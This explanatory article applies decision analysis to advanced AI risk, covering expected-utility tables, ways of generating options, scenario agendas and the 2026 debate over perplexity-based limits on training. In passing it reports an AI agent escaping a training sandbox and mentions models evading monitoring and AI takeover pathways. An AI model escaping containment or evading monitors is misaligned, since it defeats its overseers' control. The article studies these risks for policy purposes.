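# Decision analysis for choosing how to manage advanced AI risk

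## What does it mean to treat AI risk as a decision?

To treat AI risk as a decision is to ask what a particular person or body should do about it, given what they believe and want. The risk here is that advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, causes a catastrophe: human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Decision analysis is a method for comparing possible actions by how well each serves stated objectives when their outcomes are uncertain. It took shape in American universities in the 1960s, and oil companies and doctors were among those who adopted it. More recently, researchers have applied it to advanced AI and the risk of such a catastrophe.

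A decision analysis starts with a decision maker, the person or body that will act, such as a government, a company or a grant-making foundation. The options are the actions, or plans of action, that the decision maker could carry out, including doing nothing new. How an option turns out depends on circumstances that the decision maker does not control and is unsure about, so the analyst assigns a probability to each possibility. An outcome is the result of a given option under given circumstances. Objectives are what the decision maker wants for its own sake, and they determine how good each outcome is.

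The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how the parts fit together using a walk on a day when it may rain. The rows of a table are taking an umbrella and leaving it at home, the columns are rain and no rain, and each cell holds an outcome, such as a miserable wet stroll. The walker has beliefs about whether it will rain and desires about the outcomes. This layout comes from the statistician Leonard Savage.

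To compare the rows, the analyst needs one number for each. The usual number is expected utility: multiply the value (the "utility") of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. For an option f and possible circumstances s₁, s₂ and so on,

U(f) = Σ P(sᵢ) × u(f(sᵢ))

where P(sᵢ) is the probability of the circumstances, f(sᵢ) is the outcome of the option in them, and u is the utility of that outcome.

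The utilities are defined by gambles. The worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 100. An outcome in between scores 35 if the decision maker would be indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 35 percent chance of the best outcome and a 65 percent chance of the worst. Because the 0 and the 100 are conventions, one person's 35 can't be compared with another's without further assumptions. This is a problem for a government that acts on behalf of millions of people and needs a rule for combining their interests.

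### Risk analysis and decision analysis

Public arguments about AI often focus on a single number, the probability of catastrophe, which is the kind of quantity risk analysis estimates. *Risk & Decision Analysis*, an overview by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), defines risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. Risk analysis estimates those two quantities, and decision analysis evaluates what to do about them. In *The Respective Roles of Risk and Decision Analyses in Decision Support*, Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2006) distinguish the two by their use of preferences. A risk analysis can describe a danger, and even some ways of reducing it, without considering anyone's preferences, but choosing what to do requires those of a decision maker. Analysts of advanced AI risk also face two conditions that Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe as common in risk analysis: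 they have to work before anyone has identified the options, and they have no single decision maker to consult.

Suppose an analyst puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent. A government cannot do much with that number alone. It needs to know the probability under each policy it might adopt, and the downsides of each. A ban that lowered the probability to 5 percent could be well worth it or a serious mistake, depending on what people would lose by it.

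Some current models make the risk depend on the option chosen. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading AI developer and a follower to compare pauses of different lengths and to find the starting date that leaves the lowest probability of a global catastrophe. Whether the safest pause is also the best one depends on what else the decision maker cares about.

### Where the method came from

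Daniel Bernoulli proposed weighting utilities by probabilities in 1738, partly to explain why people buy insurance. *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004) describes how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea an axiomatic basis in the 1940s for gambles whose probabilities are known, and how Savage extended it in 1954 to gambles whose probabilities are unknown. In Savage's theory, a probability is a degree of belief, which a person reveals by choosing among gambles. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, at Harvard, turned the theory into a method managers could use. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that they collected such probabilities from design engineers and marketing specialists, many of them at DuPont and Ford. The name "decision analysis" first appeared in a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard of Stanford, though Raiffa had chosen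 it independently. Matheson and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Good Decisions*, trace Howard's interest to a seminar at General Electric, where somebody asked him whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Members of his circle later studied whether to seed hurricanes to weaken them.

Degrees of belief let people apply the method to an event that has never happened, but they are also an obvious weak point. Raiffa mentions the complaint that it seems wrong to build a logical system on such imperfect data, and gives Savage's answer that a poor foundation is better than none.

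Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, applied these tools to advanced AI in two 2017 papers. In *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, Barrett and Baum (2017) reduce a risk-management decision to its options and objectives. The options are all the possible actions, including doing nothing. Since there is often "an infinity of possible actions", the analyst has to pick a few, ideally so that each represents an important class. The objectives are what the decision makers are trying to achieve, and an analyst can express them in forms such as a utility function or an ethical framework. Barrett and Baum want the analysis to serve everyone involved, from governments to the people who sponsor or carry out the research, but concede that in practice an analyst can address only some of their decisions.

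Their other paper, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2017), presents a diagram of how a catastrophe could happen. Some of its nodes stand for things people can choose, such as setting up boards to review risky research, and others for things nobody chooses, such as whether self-improving AI can reach superintelligence. Barrett and Baum put no numbers in the diagram because too many of the quantities were too uncertain, so in 2017 there was a framework for AI but most of the calculation still had to be done.

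### The main options

Four kinds of option come up often. Relinquishment means not developing advanced AI, either ever or for the foreseeable future. A pause halts work to raise AI capability until a set date or until some condition is met. Pacing uses rules to slow the growth of capability without stopping it. Safety research is work to reduce the chance that AI systems cause a catastrophe, or to estimate that chance. Decision makers can combine safety research with any of the other three, so they are often choosing between combinations.

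Barrett and Baum name relinquishment and safety research as important classes of options. Pauses and pacing have had more attention since. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. No pause followed (*Against Coercion*, 2026). AI companies' leaders have since talked about slowing down rather than stopping. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that at the end of November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how smart superintelligence may get, with safeguards in place before each step up. On the same day Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports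 that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend).

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. The decision maker is a government that can bind every developer. It can let developers build advanced AI now, impose a pause, or relinquish advanced AI. The government is uncertain only about whether advanced AI is easy or hard to make safe, and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is hard.

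| Option | Score if safety is easy (60%) | Score if safety is hard (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Pause | 85 | 35 | 65 |
| Relinquish | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Developing now leads to the best outcome if safety is easy and to catastrophe if it is hard. If safety is easy, a pause scores 15 points lower than developing now because it needlessly delays the benefits of AI. If safety is hard, a pause gives researchers time to work on it, though perhaps not enough. Relinquishment leads to the same middling outcome in both cases because advanced AI is never built.

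The pause has the highest expected utility, by a modest margin. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 35 = 65, compared with 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 for developing now and 50 for relinquishment, whatever the probabilities.

It is more useful to know how far the 40 percent could move before a different option became best. If p is the probability that safety is hard, developing now has an expected utility of 100 − 100p, the pause has 85 − 50p, and relinquishment stays at 50. Developing now and the pause are equal at p = 0.3, and the pause and relinquishment are equal at p = 0.7. So developing now is best when the probability that safety is hard is below 30 percent, the pause between 30 and 70 percent, and relinquishment above 70 percent.

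### Facts, values and available options

People who disagree about AI policy may be disputing different things, and the table helps identify which. The simplest case is a disagreement about p. Someone who puts p at 20 percent gets 80 for developing now and 75 for the pause, and would develop now. Someone who puts it at 75 percent gets 25 and 47.5, and would relinquish for the certain 50. These two could agree on every score in the table and still recommend opposite policies. People at 35 and 65 percent would both choose the pause, so their disagreement about p doesn't affect this choice.

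Actual opinions about how difficult safety is range from below the lower threshold to above the upper one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty "could lie anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible", and recommends that any centralised project to build advanced AI put serious effort into finding out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the same range of expert opinion and concludes that the world should prepare for a long pause in case one is needed. In the example, that reasoning holds for anyone who puts p between 30 and 70 percent. It would not persuade someone who is confident that p is 10 percent, and someone who puts p at 80 percent would have to weigh preparing for a pause against relinquishment.

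The scores can also depend on disputed facts. Suppose a pause when safety is hard either gives researchers enough time, which is worth 85, or ends in catastrophe, which is worth 0. Its score of 35 then implies a chance of success of about 41 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes an argument, which supporters of fast development could use, that this chance is lower than it looks. Progress in alignment research may depend on studying the most capable systems and using them as researchers, so a slowdown in AI would slow the safety work too. If that is right, the 35 should be lower. With p still at 40 percent, developing now becomes the better choice once the score falls below 22.5, which implies a chance of success of about 26 percent. Evidence could in principle settle this dispute, because it is about how research works.

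Evidence cannot settle what a world without advanced AI is worth. Someone who thinks that ordinary human life as it is now, diseases included, is already most of what matters might give relinquishment 70 where the table has 50. At p = 40 percent, relinquishment then beats the pause by 70 to 65, even though this person accepts every factual claim behind the original table. Values can also enter through definitions. In their pathways model, Barrett and Baum assume for the sake of analysis that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. They acknowledge that people could dispute this, and anyone who does will give some outcomes much lower scores.

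People may also disagree about which options belong in the table. *Against Coercion* holds that all current efforts to slow AI development have failed, which could suggest that no real decision maker can choose a pause. Without the pause in the table, developing now beats relinquishment whenever p is below 50 percent. The government at 40 percent would then develop now and one at 60 percent would relinquish, although both would have chosen the pause if it were available. A single company can stop its own training runs but not its competitors', so "pause" is a different option for a company than for a group of governments with a treaty, and the company has no reason to use the governments' scores.

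### What the method claims to offer

The people who developed decision analysis make fairly modest claims for it. Barrett and Baum write that the methods do not necessarily offer a "right" way of proceeding and that there is an art to using them. They do promise transparency and help in separating technical questions from questions of value. Smith and von Winterfeldt would judge an analysis by whether decision makers find it useful and whether it leads them to better decisions. The second is hard to find out, as they admit, and would be harder still for a choice that humanity makes once.

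Howard says in Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering 'decision analysis'* that the outcome of a decision is no measure of its quality. In the example, a government that pauses gets 85 if safety turns out to be easy, when developing at once would have given it 100. If safety turns out to be hard, it gets 35, when relinquishment would have given it 50. Critics will be able to say afterwards that the pause was a mistake in either case, even though it has the highest expected utility at a probability of 40 percent.

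## How is an unlimited range of possible actions cut to a few?

The worked example did not explain where the government's three options came from. Barrett and Baum would pick a few options from the infinitely many possible, each representing an important class, but the analyst still has to identify the classes and choose a good option from each. The analysis then compares the options on this short list.

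### How quickly options multiply

Take just one kind of policy, a restriction on AI development, and describe it coarsely by five features.

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Who acts | one company; one national government; a group of governments under a treaty |
| What they restrict | large training runs; measured capability; public release; the use of AI in AI research |
| How strictly | a duty to report; a cap; a ban |
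| What triggers it | nothing, it starts at once; a model passes a capability test; a serious accident |
| How long it lasts | six months; two years; until researchers meet a safety condition; permanently |

Picking one value from each row gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 432 policies. An analyst who spent a working day on each would need almost two years. The true number is far higher, because a cap can be set at any level and a pause can last any number of days. Adding a row with three possible budgets for safety research would raise the total to 1,296. An option can also be a plan with one policy for now, a second in case safety research goes well and a third in case it goes badly. With 432 policies to choose from at each point, a government has 432³ such plans, or about 81 million.

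Actual lawmaking is varied too. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the 2024 total, and enacted almost 150. The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes and rogue AI systems, but the media calls them all "AI legislation".

### One option from each class

The most direct method is to collect what people have proposed, group the proposals that work in similar ways, and take one from each group. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, collects proposals for advanced AI and groups them, separating what society should do from how to build the AI. Society could do nothing, integrate AI into its legal and economic systems, regulate research, enhance human abilities so that people keep up, or give up the technology. Builders could constrain an AI from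 outside, for example by confining it to an isolated computer, or design the AI itself to be safe.

Barrett and Baum cite this survey for the range of options from which they single out relinquishment and safety research. Elsewhere in the same paper they group the possibilities differently, into three sets of policies:

- Governments and companies could regulate research within their own jurisdictions and seek treaties. This could be costly, could hamper harmless research, and would probably leave some countries outside.
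- Security agencies could covertly attack risky projects, as someone reportedly did to Iran's nuclear programme with the Stuxnet virus. This might slow a project for a while, but it could also cause a popular backlash and teach developers to hide.
- Governments, companies and foundations could pay for safety measures. These might still take longer to develop than the AI.

If an analyst starts with only relinquishment and safety research as options, neither represents covert attack well. The analyst will therefore never recommend covert attack or learn whether it should be rejected.

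A representative is good to within ε points if no option in its class scores more than ε points above it. If this holds for every class, the winner on the short list is at most ε points worse than the best option in any of the classes, because the best option belongs to some class, that class's representative scores at most ε points less, and the winner scores at least as well as that representative.

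In the worked example, the pause has an expected utility of 65 and developing now has 60. A version of developing now with extra safety testing would still rank below the pause if it scored 63, but if it scored 68, the analyst would have rejected a class containing an option better than the listed pause. Calculating ε requires scoring the whole class, but an analyst can score two or three deliberately different members and see how far apart they are.

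### Working back from objectives

Collecting existing proposals misses options that nobody has thought of yet. Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, argued in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) that people tend to start with the options in front of them and use their values only to choose between them. In his method, the decision maker starts with values, writing down everything they hope to achieve or avoid. They ask why each item matters until they reach things they want for their own sake, which are the objectives. Then they ask how they could achieve each objective, inventing options as if that objective were the only one. Next, they look for options that serve two objectives at once, then three, and try to combine the best ideas.

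In 2015, Keeney and Johannes Siebert published five studies that tested the approach on decisions that mattered personally to the participants. Unaided, participants thought of fewer than half of their options, and the options they overlooked were on average as good as the ones they found. Participants prompted with objectives thought of more and better options. The effect may be smaller for governments because they have expert staff, although experts also have less to draw on when a problem is new.

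Barrett and Baum supply a way to do this for AI, although they present it as a tool for estimating risk. A fault tree splits an unwanted event into the conditions that together produce it. In their simple tree, a superintelligence causes a catastrophe if it is physically possible to build one, somebody does build it, it gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and its actions are unsafe. Its actions are unsafe if its goals are unsafe and nothing deters it. In probabilities, with each factor conditional on the ones before it,

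P(catastrophe) = P(possible) × P(built) × P(dominant) × P(unsafe goals) × P(not deterred)

An analyst who wants to avoid catastrophe can ask who could lower each factor. Nobody can change what is physically possible. Relinquishment lowers the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, and safety research lowers the chance that its goals are unsafe. The other two factors lead to options that are easier to forget, such as denying AI systems control of weapons and money, or preparing ways to stop a hostile system. Halving any one factor halves the product, so coming late in the chain does not make a class of options unimportant.

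The tree also has a branch where either of two conditions is enough. People could build a superintelligence directly, or build a weaker "seed" AI that designs its successors. Closing one route does little good if developers can easily take the other, so an option for this branch has to deal with both.

The method can also change the list of actors. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) start from three jobs that business and civil society could do: managing risks inside AI companies, giving companies incentives to be safe, and keeping society stable while AI changes it. They then specify actions for each job. For example, insurers, investors and large customers could make safety a condition of doing business. None of these three actors appears in the table of 432 policies, and adding them would double it to 864.

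### Strategy tables

Another approach is to start with the long list of combinations and look for a few that make sense as wholes. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer at the California Institute of Technology, developed morphological analysis in the 1940s and used it to work out what kinds of jet engine were possible. The analyst lists the features of a problem and the values each can take, as in the table above, and then strikes out combinations that contradict themselves. Later practitioners did this by checking values in pairs, which saves a lot of work because there are usually far fewer pairs than combinations. The AI table has 432 combinations but only 115 pairs of values from different rows.

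Three of those pairs look like poor candidates:

- A company can't credibly bind itself permanently, since its next managers could change their minds.
- A group of governments would need longer than six months to negotiate a six-month treaty.
- A duty to report that lasts six months would reveal little about a trend.

Removing every policy that contains one of these pairs leaves 336. More rules would remove more policies, but most of the combinations are consistent, and consistency is not a reason to prefer one to another.

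Ronald Howard and his colleagues used a similar table in decision analysis, with a different way of reading it. In a strategy table, each column is a choice that the decision maker has to make. The analyst thinks of a theme, such as "slow everyone down together", and picks the value in each column that fits it best. The themes should differ enough that comparing them teaches the decision maker something. Five themes reduce the 432 to this:

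| Strategy | Who acts | What they restrict | How strictly | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | One government | Measured capability | Report | At once | Permanently |
| Company pause | One company | Large training runs | Ban | Serious accident | Six months |
| Pacing | Governments under a treaty | Measured capability | Cap | At once | Until a safety condition holds |
| Conditional pause | Governments under a treaty | Large training runs | Ban | Capability test | Until a safety condition holds |
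| Relinquishment | Governments under a treaty | Large training runs | Ban | At once | Permanently |

Each row resembles something people have done or proposed. For example, Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost".

The analyst still has to add the option of doing nothing new, because every one of the 432 policies restricts something. It also helps to look for values that no strategy uses, which here are public release, the use of AI in AI research, and two years. Someone who thinks the greatest danger is AI systems designing their own successors should add a strategy that restricts the use of AI in AI research. The government in the worked example can bind every developer, so it can drop the company pause. If it also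 drops disclosure as too weak to matter, it is left with the example's three options plus pacing.

Curl and Rozenshtein organize actual legislation in a similar way, by the harm a law addresses (sorted into six categories), the factors that should guide its design, and the actor it targets. They aim to help people understand existing bills, but analysts could also use an empty cell in such a grid to find a new option.

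### Scenarios

A strategy table describes what one decision maker does. A scenario describes how events might unfold when several actors respond to one another. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reduce the possible courses of AI development to four:

- In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use them.
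- In US National Project, the US government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over AI development worldwide.
- In Light-Touch, private companies continue with little government intervention, much as they did in 2025.
- In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold AI at a safe level by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

Barnett and Scher took these partly from other people's writing. The national project comes from stories told by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, and the sabotage scenario resembles an earlier proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. For each scenario they ask what would have to be true for it to happen, what its main difficulties are, how actors could reduce those or move to another scenario, and what success would look like. These questions organise a catalogue of about 400 research topics. They also rate each scenario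 on four risks:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Lock-in here means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. An analyst could use these ratings to shorten the list further by looking for dominance, where one option is at least as good as another in every respect and better in at least one. Off Switch and Halt dominates all three alternatives. If it were unavailable, Threat of Sabotage would still dominate US National Project, but not Light-Touch, which has a lower risk of war.

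Ruling out options on these ratings alone would be premature. The ratings are the judgments of Barnett and Scher, two researchers who favour a halt, and they cover only risks. The same researchers list difficulty of implementation and slow AI benefits among the drawbacks of a halt, and fast economic benefit among the advantages of Light-Touch. Once benefits are included, the halt no longer dominates, and the analyst has to weigh the case for it against its drawbacks.

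No country can choose the Threat of Sabotage scenario alone, because it depends on what rivals can see and are willing to attack. To turn the scenarios into options, an analyst has to ask what a particular decision maker could do in each. The agenda does this best where it treats an off switch and a halt as separate options. Governments could build the off switch now, while they still disagree about whether to use it, and someone who thinks a halt is probably a mistake might still want the switch.

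### Asking experts which options to keep

Analysts can also ask experts. In a Delphi study, a method RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. This is meant to let them learn from each other without deferring to the most outspoken members.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a RAND study of 11 categories of legal and policy measures. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the researchers asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy how well each category could give developers reasons to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

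The experts considered most of the categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the end they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most. They judged incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, to be the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors ranked last. The panel also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

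An analyst who considered only the options this panel found promising might keep disclosure from the strategy table and would probably drop the treaties. The result is some evidence about American politics in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about what a group of governments could agree to, which the panel was not asked about. Political conditions can also change in less than five to ten years. By late 2026, the heads of OpenAI were themselves proposing common limits.

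Low feasibility alone is also not enough reason to discard an option. Suppose the government in the worked example tries to impose a pause and has a probability q of succeeding. A successful pause has an expected utility of 65. If the attempt fails, developers carry on as they would have, which has an expected utility of 60. The attempt is then worth 65q + 60(1 − q), or 60 + 5q, which exceeds 60 for any q above zero. If the money and political effort spent on the attempt reduce expected utility by 2 points, it is worth making when q is above 40 percent. The analyst needs separate estimates of the probability of success, the gain from success and the loss from failure, but a panel's rating of "infeasible" combines all three, and they are hard to separate afterwards.

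### Dials instead of lists

Some analysts avoid a list and treat the choice as a quantity they can vary continuously, such as the date on which developers may launch advanced AI. Suppose that a safe launch would score close to 100 on the 100-point scale, where catastrophe scores 0, and that another month of delay would reduce the benefits by half a point. Then delay is worth extending as long as another month lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about half a percentage point. The analyst does not have to decide in advance whether to consider 6, 12 or 18 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats timing this way in searching for the safest starting date for a pause.

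Several dials can share a constraint. A company might divide its computing power among raising capability, safety research and serving customers, with shares x₁, x₂ and x₃ such that

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, and no share is negative

Any two of the shares determine the third, so only two numbers have to be chosen. There are 66 possible divisions in steps of ten percentage points and 5,151 in steps of one point. Listing them all is impractical, so models of how to divide compute use a formula for the expected utility of each division.

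Reducing the options to different values of one variable can hold constant, or ignore, everything the analyst left out. A launch date, for example, doesn't specify what developers do while they wait. In late 2026 the leading AI companies argued publicly about a variable that raised the same problem.

### A limit on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure how far AI has advanced. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens,

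log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to this power. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the essay's description of the policy. Developers would commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin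 reports that they want limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where that threshold should lie, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

This is an appealing way to cut down the options because it replaces hundreds of possible restrictions with one number, which a company can measure for each model. That number has also been changing fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the AI evaluator METR, fit a trend to the figures OpenAI published. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Models would take about eleven months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the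 old rate, and less than seven weeks at the new one.

But developers train models in two main stages, and perplexity measures the result of only the first. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but notes that pretraining loss (here, another name for log-perplexity) does not depend on reinforcement learning.

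Kaplan's reply, as reported in the Chinese news article *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026), compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have permitted most of the company's progress in those years.

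Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same held at the leading companies, a perplexity limit today could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, particularly because companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict.

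Kaplan expects them to do that, and considers it a danger in itself. According to 凤凰网科技, he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk than pretraining of producing AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. So a limit that slowed pretraining could move research towards the riskier stage. An analyst who modelled the policy as a single number, with everything else fixed, would account for the slowdown but miss the shift towards reinforcement learning.

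A company could also worsen its perplexity on purpose, at almost no cost, without making its model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". By the formula above, a model that gave tokens with that letter no probability would have an infinite log-perplexity on any text that contained one. Even without cheating, comparing companies' perplexities is a problem. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the average per token. If two models find a text equally hard but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 182, a log-perplexity of 0.70 for the first is equivalent to 0.50 for the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion,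 but companies would still be testing on different texts.

Pachocki was aware of much of this, and Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties from his essay, including comparison between companies and advances outside pretraining. They think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other pacing rules, and could be one part of a better set. Kaplan would similarly track loss alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks that how much development work AI does and how well people can monitor it deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

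These additions would make the limits harder to evade. They would also bring back some of the original difficulty of having too many options, because someone would have to choose a limit for each measure. Four measures with three possible limits each give 81 policies.

### Small worlds

Every method so far replaces a large problem with a smaller one. Leonard Savage considered when this is legitimate in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He contrasted the proverbs "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", and his theory formalizes the first. Taken literally, it requires a person to choose a single plan for their whole life, with a response to everything that could happen. Savage thought this absurd even for planning a picnic, so in practice people apply the theory to smaller problems, which he called small worlds.

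A small world leaves out distinctions. Each of its circumstances is a group of more detailed ones, so "safety is hard" covers countless ways in which it could be hard. Similarly, an outcome in the small world is an action with uncertain results in the larger, more detailed one. Savage's example was a man deciding whether to buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his money. In the small world these are three definite outcomes, but how much he will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday in a warm place, and he would regret buying either car if he soon ran short of money.

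For expected utility, the condition for getting the same answer is easy to write down. Let B be a group of detailed circumstances s that the small world treats as one. The score for option f in B must be

u(f, B) = Σ P(s | B) × u(f(s)), summed over every s in B

A group's score should be the average of its detailed scores, weighted by how likely each detailed case is within the group. If every cell in the small table meets this condition, and each group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, the small table gives every option the same expected utility as the large one.

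The pause's score of 35 when safety is hard meets the condition if it is the average of the two cases described earlier, a 41 percent chance of success and otherwise catastrophe. An analyst might instead enter the score for the likelier result, catastrophe, which is 0. The expected utility of the pause would then be 0.6 × 85 = 51, and developing now, at 60, would become the best option solely because of how the analyst summarised the cases.

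The value in the cell also has to account for what the government does next. When a pause that gives researchers enough time ends, the government must decide whether and how to resume, and the pause is worth 85 only if the government decides reasonably well.

Savage saw a deeper problem, which is that people's choices within a small world can satisfy all his rules for consistent preference and still imply definite probabilities that differ from the ones they would reach in the larger world. He thought it unlikely that this would mislead anyone, but he could not find a usable test for it and considered that a reason for caution. Analysts of AI policy can at least enlarge the small world a little, by splitting "safety is hard" into two cases or adding pacing to the options, and check whether the pause is still the best option.

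## When does a short list mislead?

An analyst can score every option on the short list correctly and still recommend the wrong one. A good option may be missing, one entry may cover several very different options, or the top-scoring option may be something no decision maker can carry out.

### A missing option

If the worked example leaves out the pause, developing now has the highest score, with 60 points, although the government could have had 65. Nothing in the remaining table shows this loss. The probabilities and scores are still correct, and varying the 40 percent only moves the government between the two extremes.

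The size of the loss depends on p, the probability that safety is hard. Below 30 percent and above 70 percent, the government loses nothing because the pause would not have scored highest. The loss peaks at 10 points when p is 50 percent, where the pause scores 60 and the other two options score 50 each. So a near tie between two extreme options is a good reason to look for a third.

The same thing can happen in published models. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) first compares how long people alive today could expect to live if superintelligence were launched immediately or never. Launching immediately gives the longer life expectancy even at very high risks of extinction. When Bostrom adds the option of launching later, waiting gives a longer life expectancy still at many of those risk levels, because safety research continues in the meantime.

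In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney tested how often people leave out objectives that are important to them. Participants listed their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, such as choosing an internship. They then ticked every objective that was relevant to them on a much longer master list and rated how important each one was. Across three studies, participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later ticked, and they rated the missing ones about as important as the ones they had thought of. A case study at a high-tech firm gave a similar result. Some participants probably ticked items just because they were on the list, so "nearly half" may be too high, but the importance ratings suggest that the omissions weren't all trivial.

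Siebert and Keeney's studies found the same pattern for options: people thought of fewer than half of them. If a decision maker has ten options but thinks of only four, and good options are as likely to come to mind as bad ones, there is a 60 percent chance that the best option is missed. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of ten options scores about 91 on average and the best of four scores 80. The expected loss is therefore about 11 points, more than twice the 5 points that separate the pause from developing now in the worked example.

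In 2010 Bond, Carlson and Keeney tried several ways of helping people think of more objectives. Naming categories for them to think about worked well, and so did warning them that they had missed important objectives before asking them to try again. Giving them sample objectives helped less. An analyst of AI policy could use the first two methods, for example by asking separately about companies, governments, insurers and chip makers.

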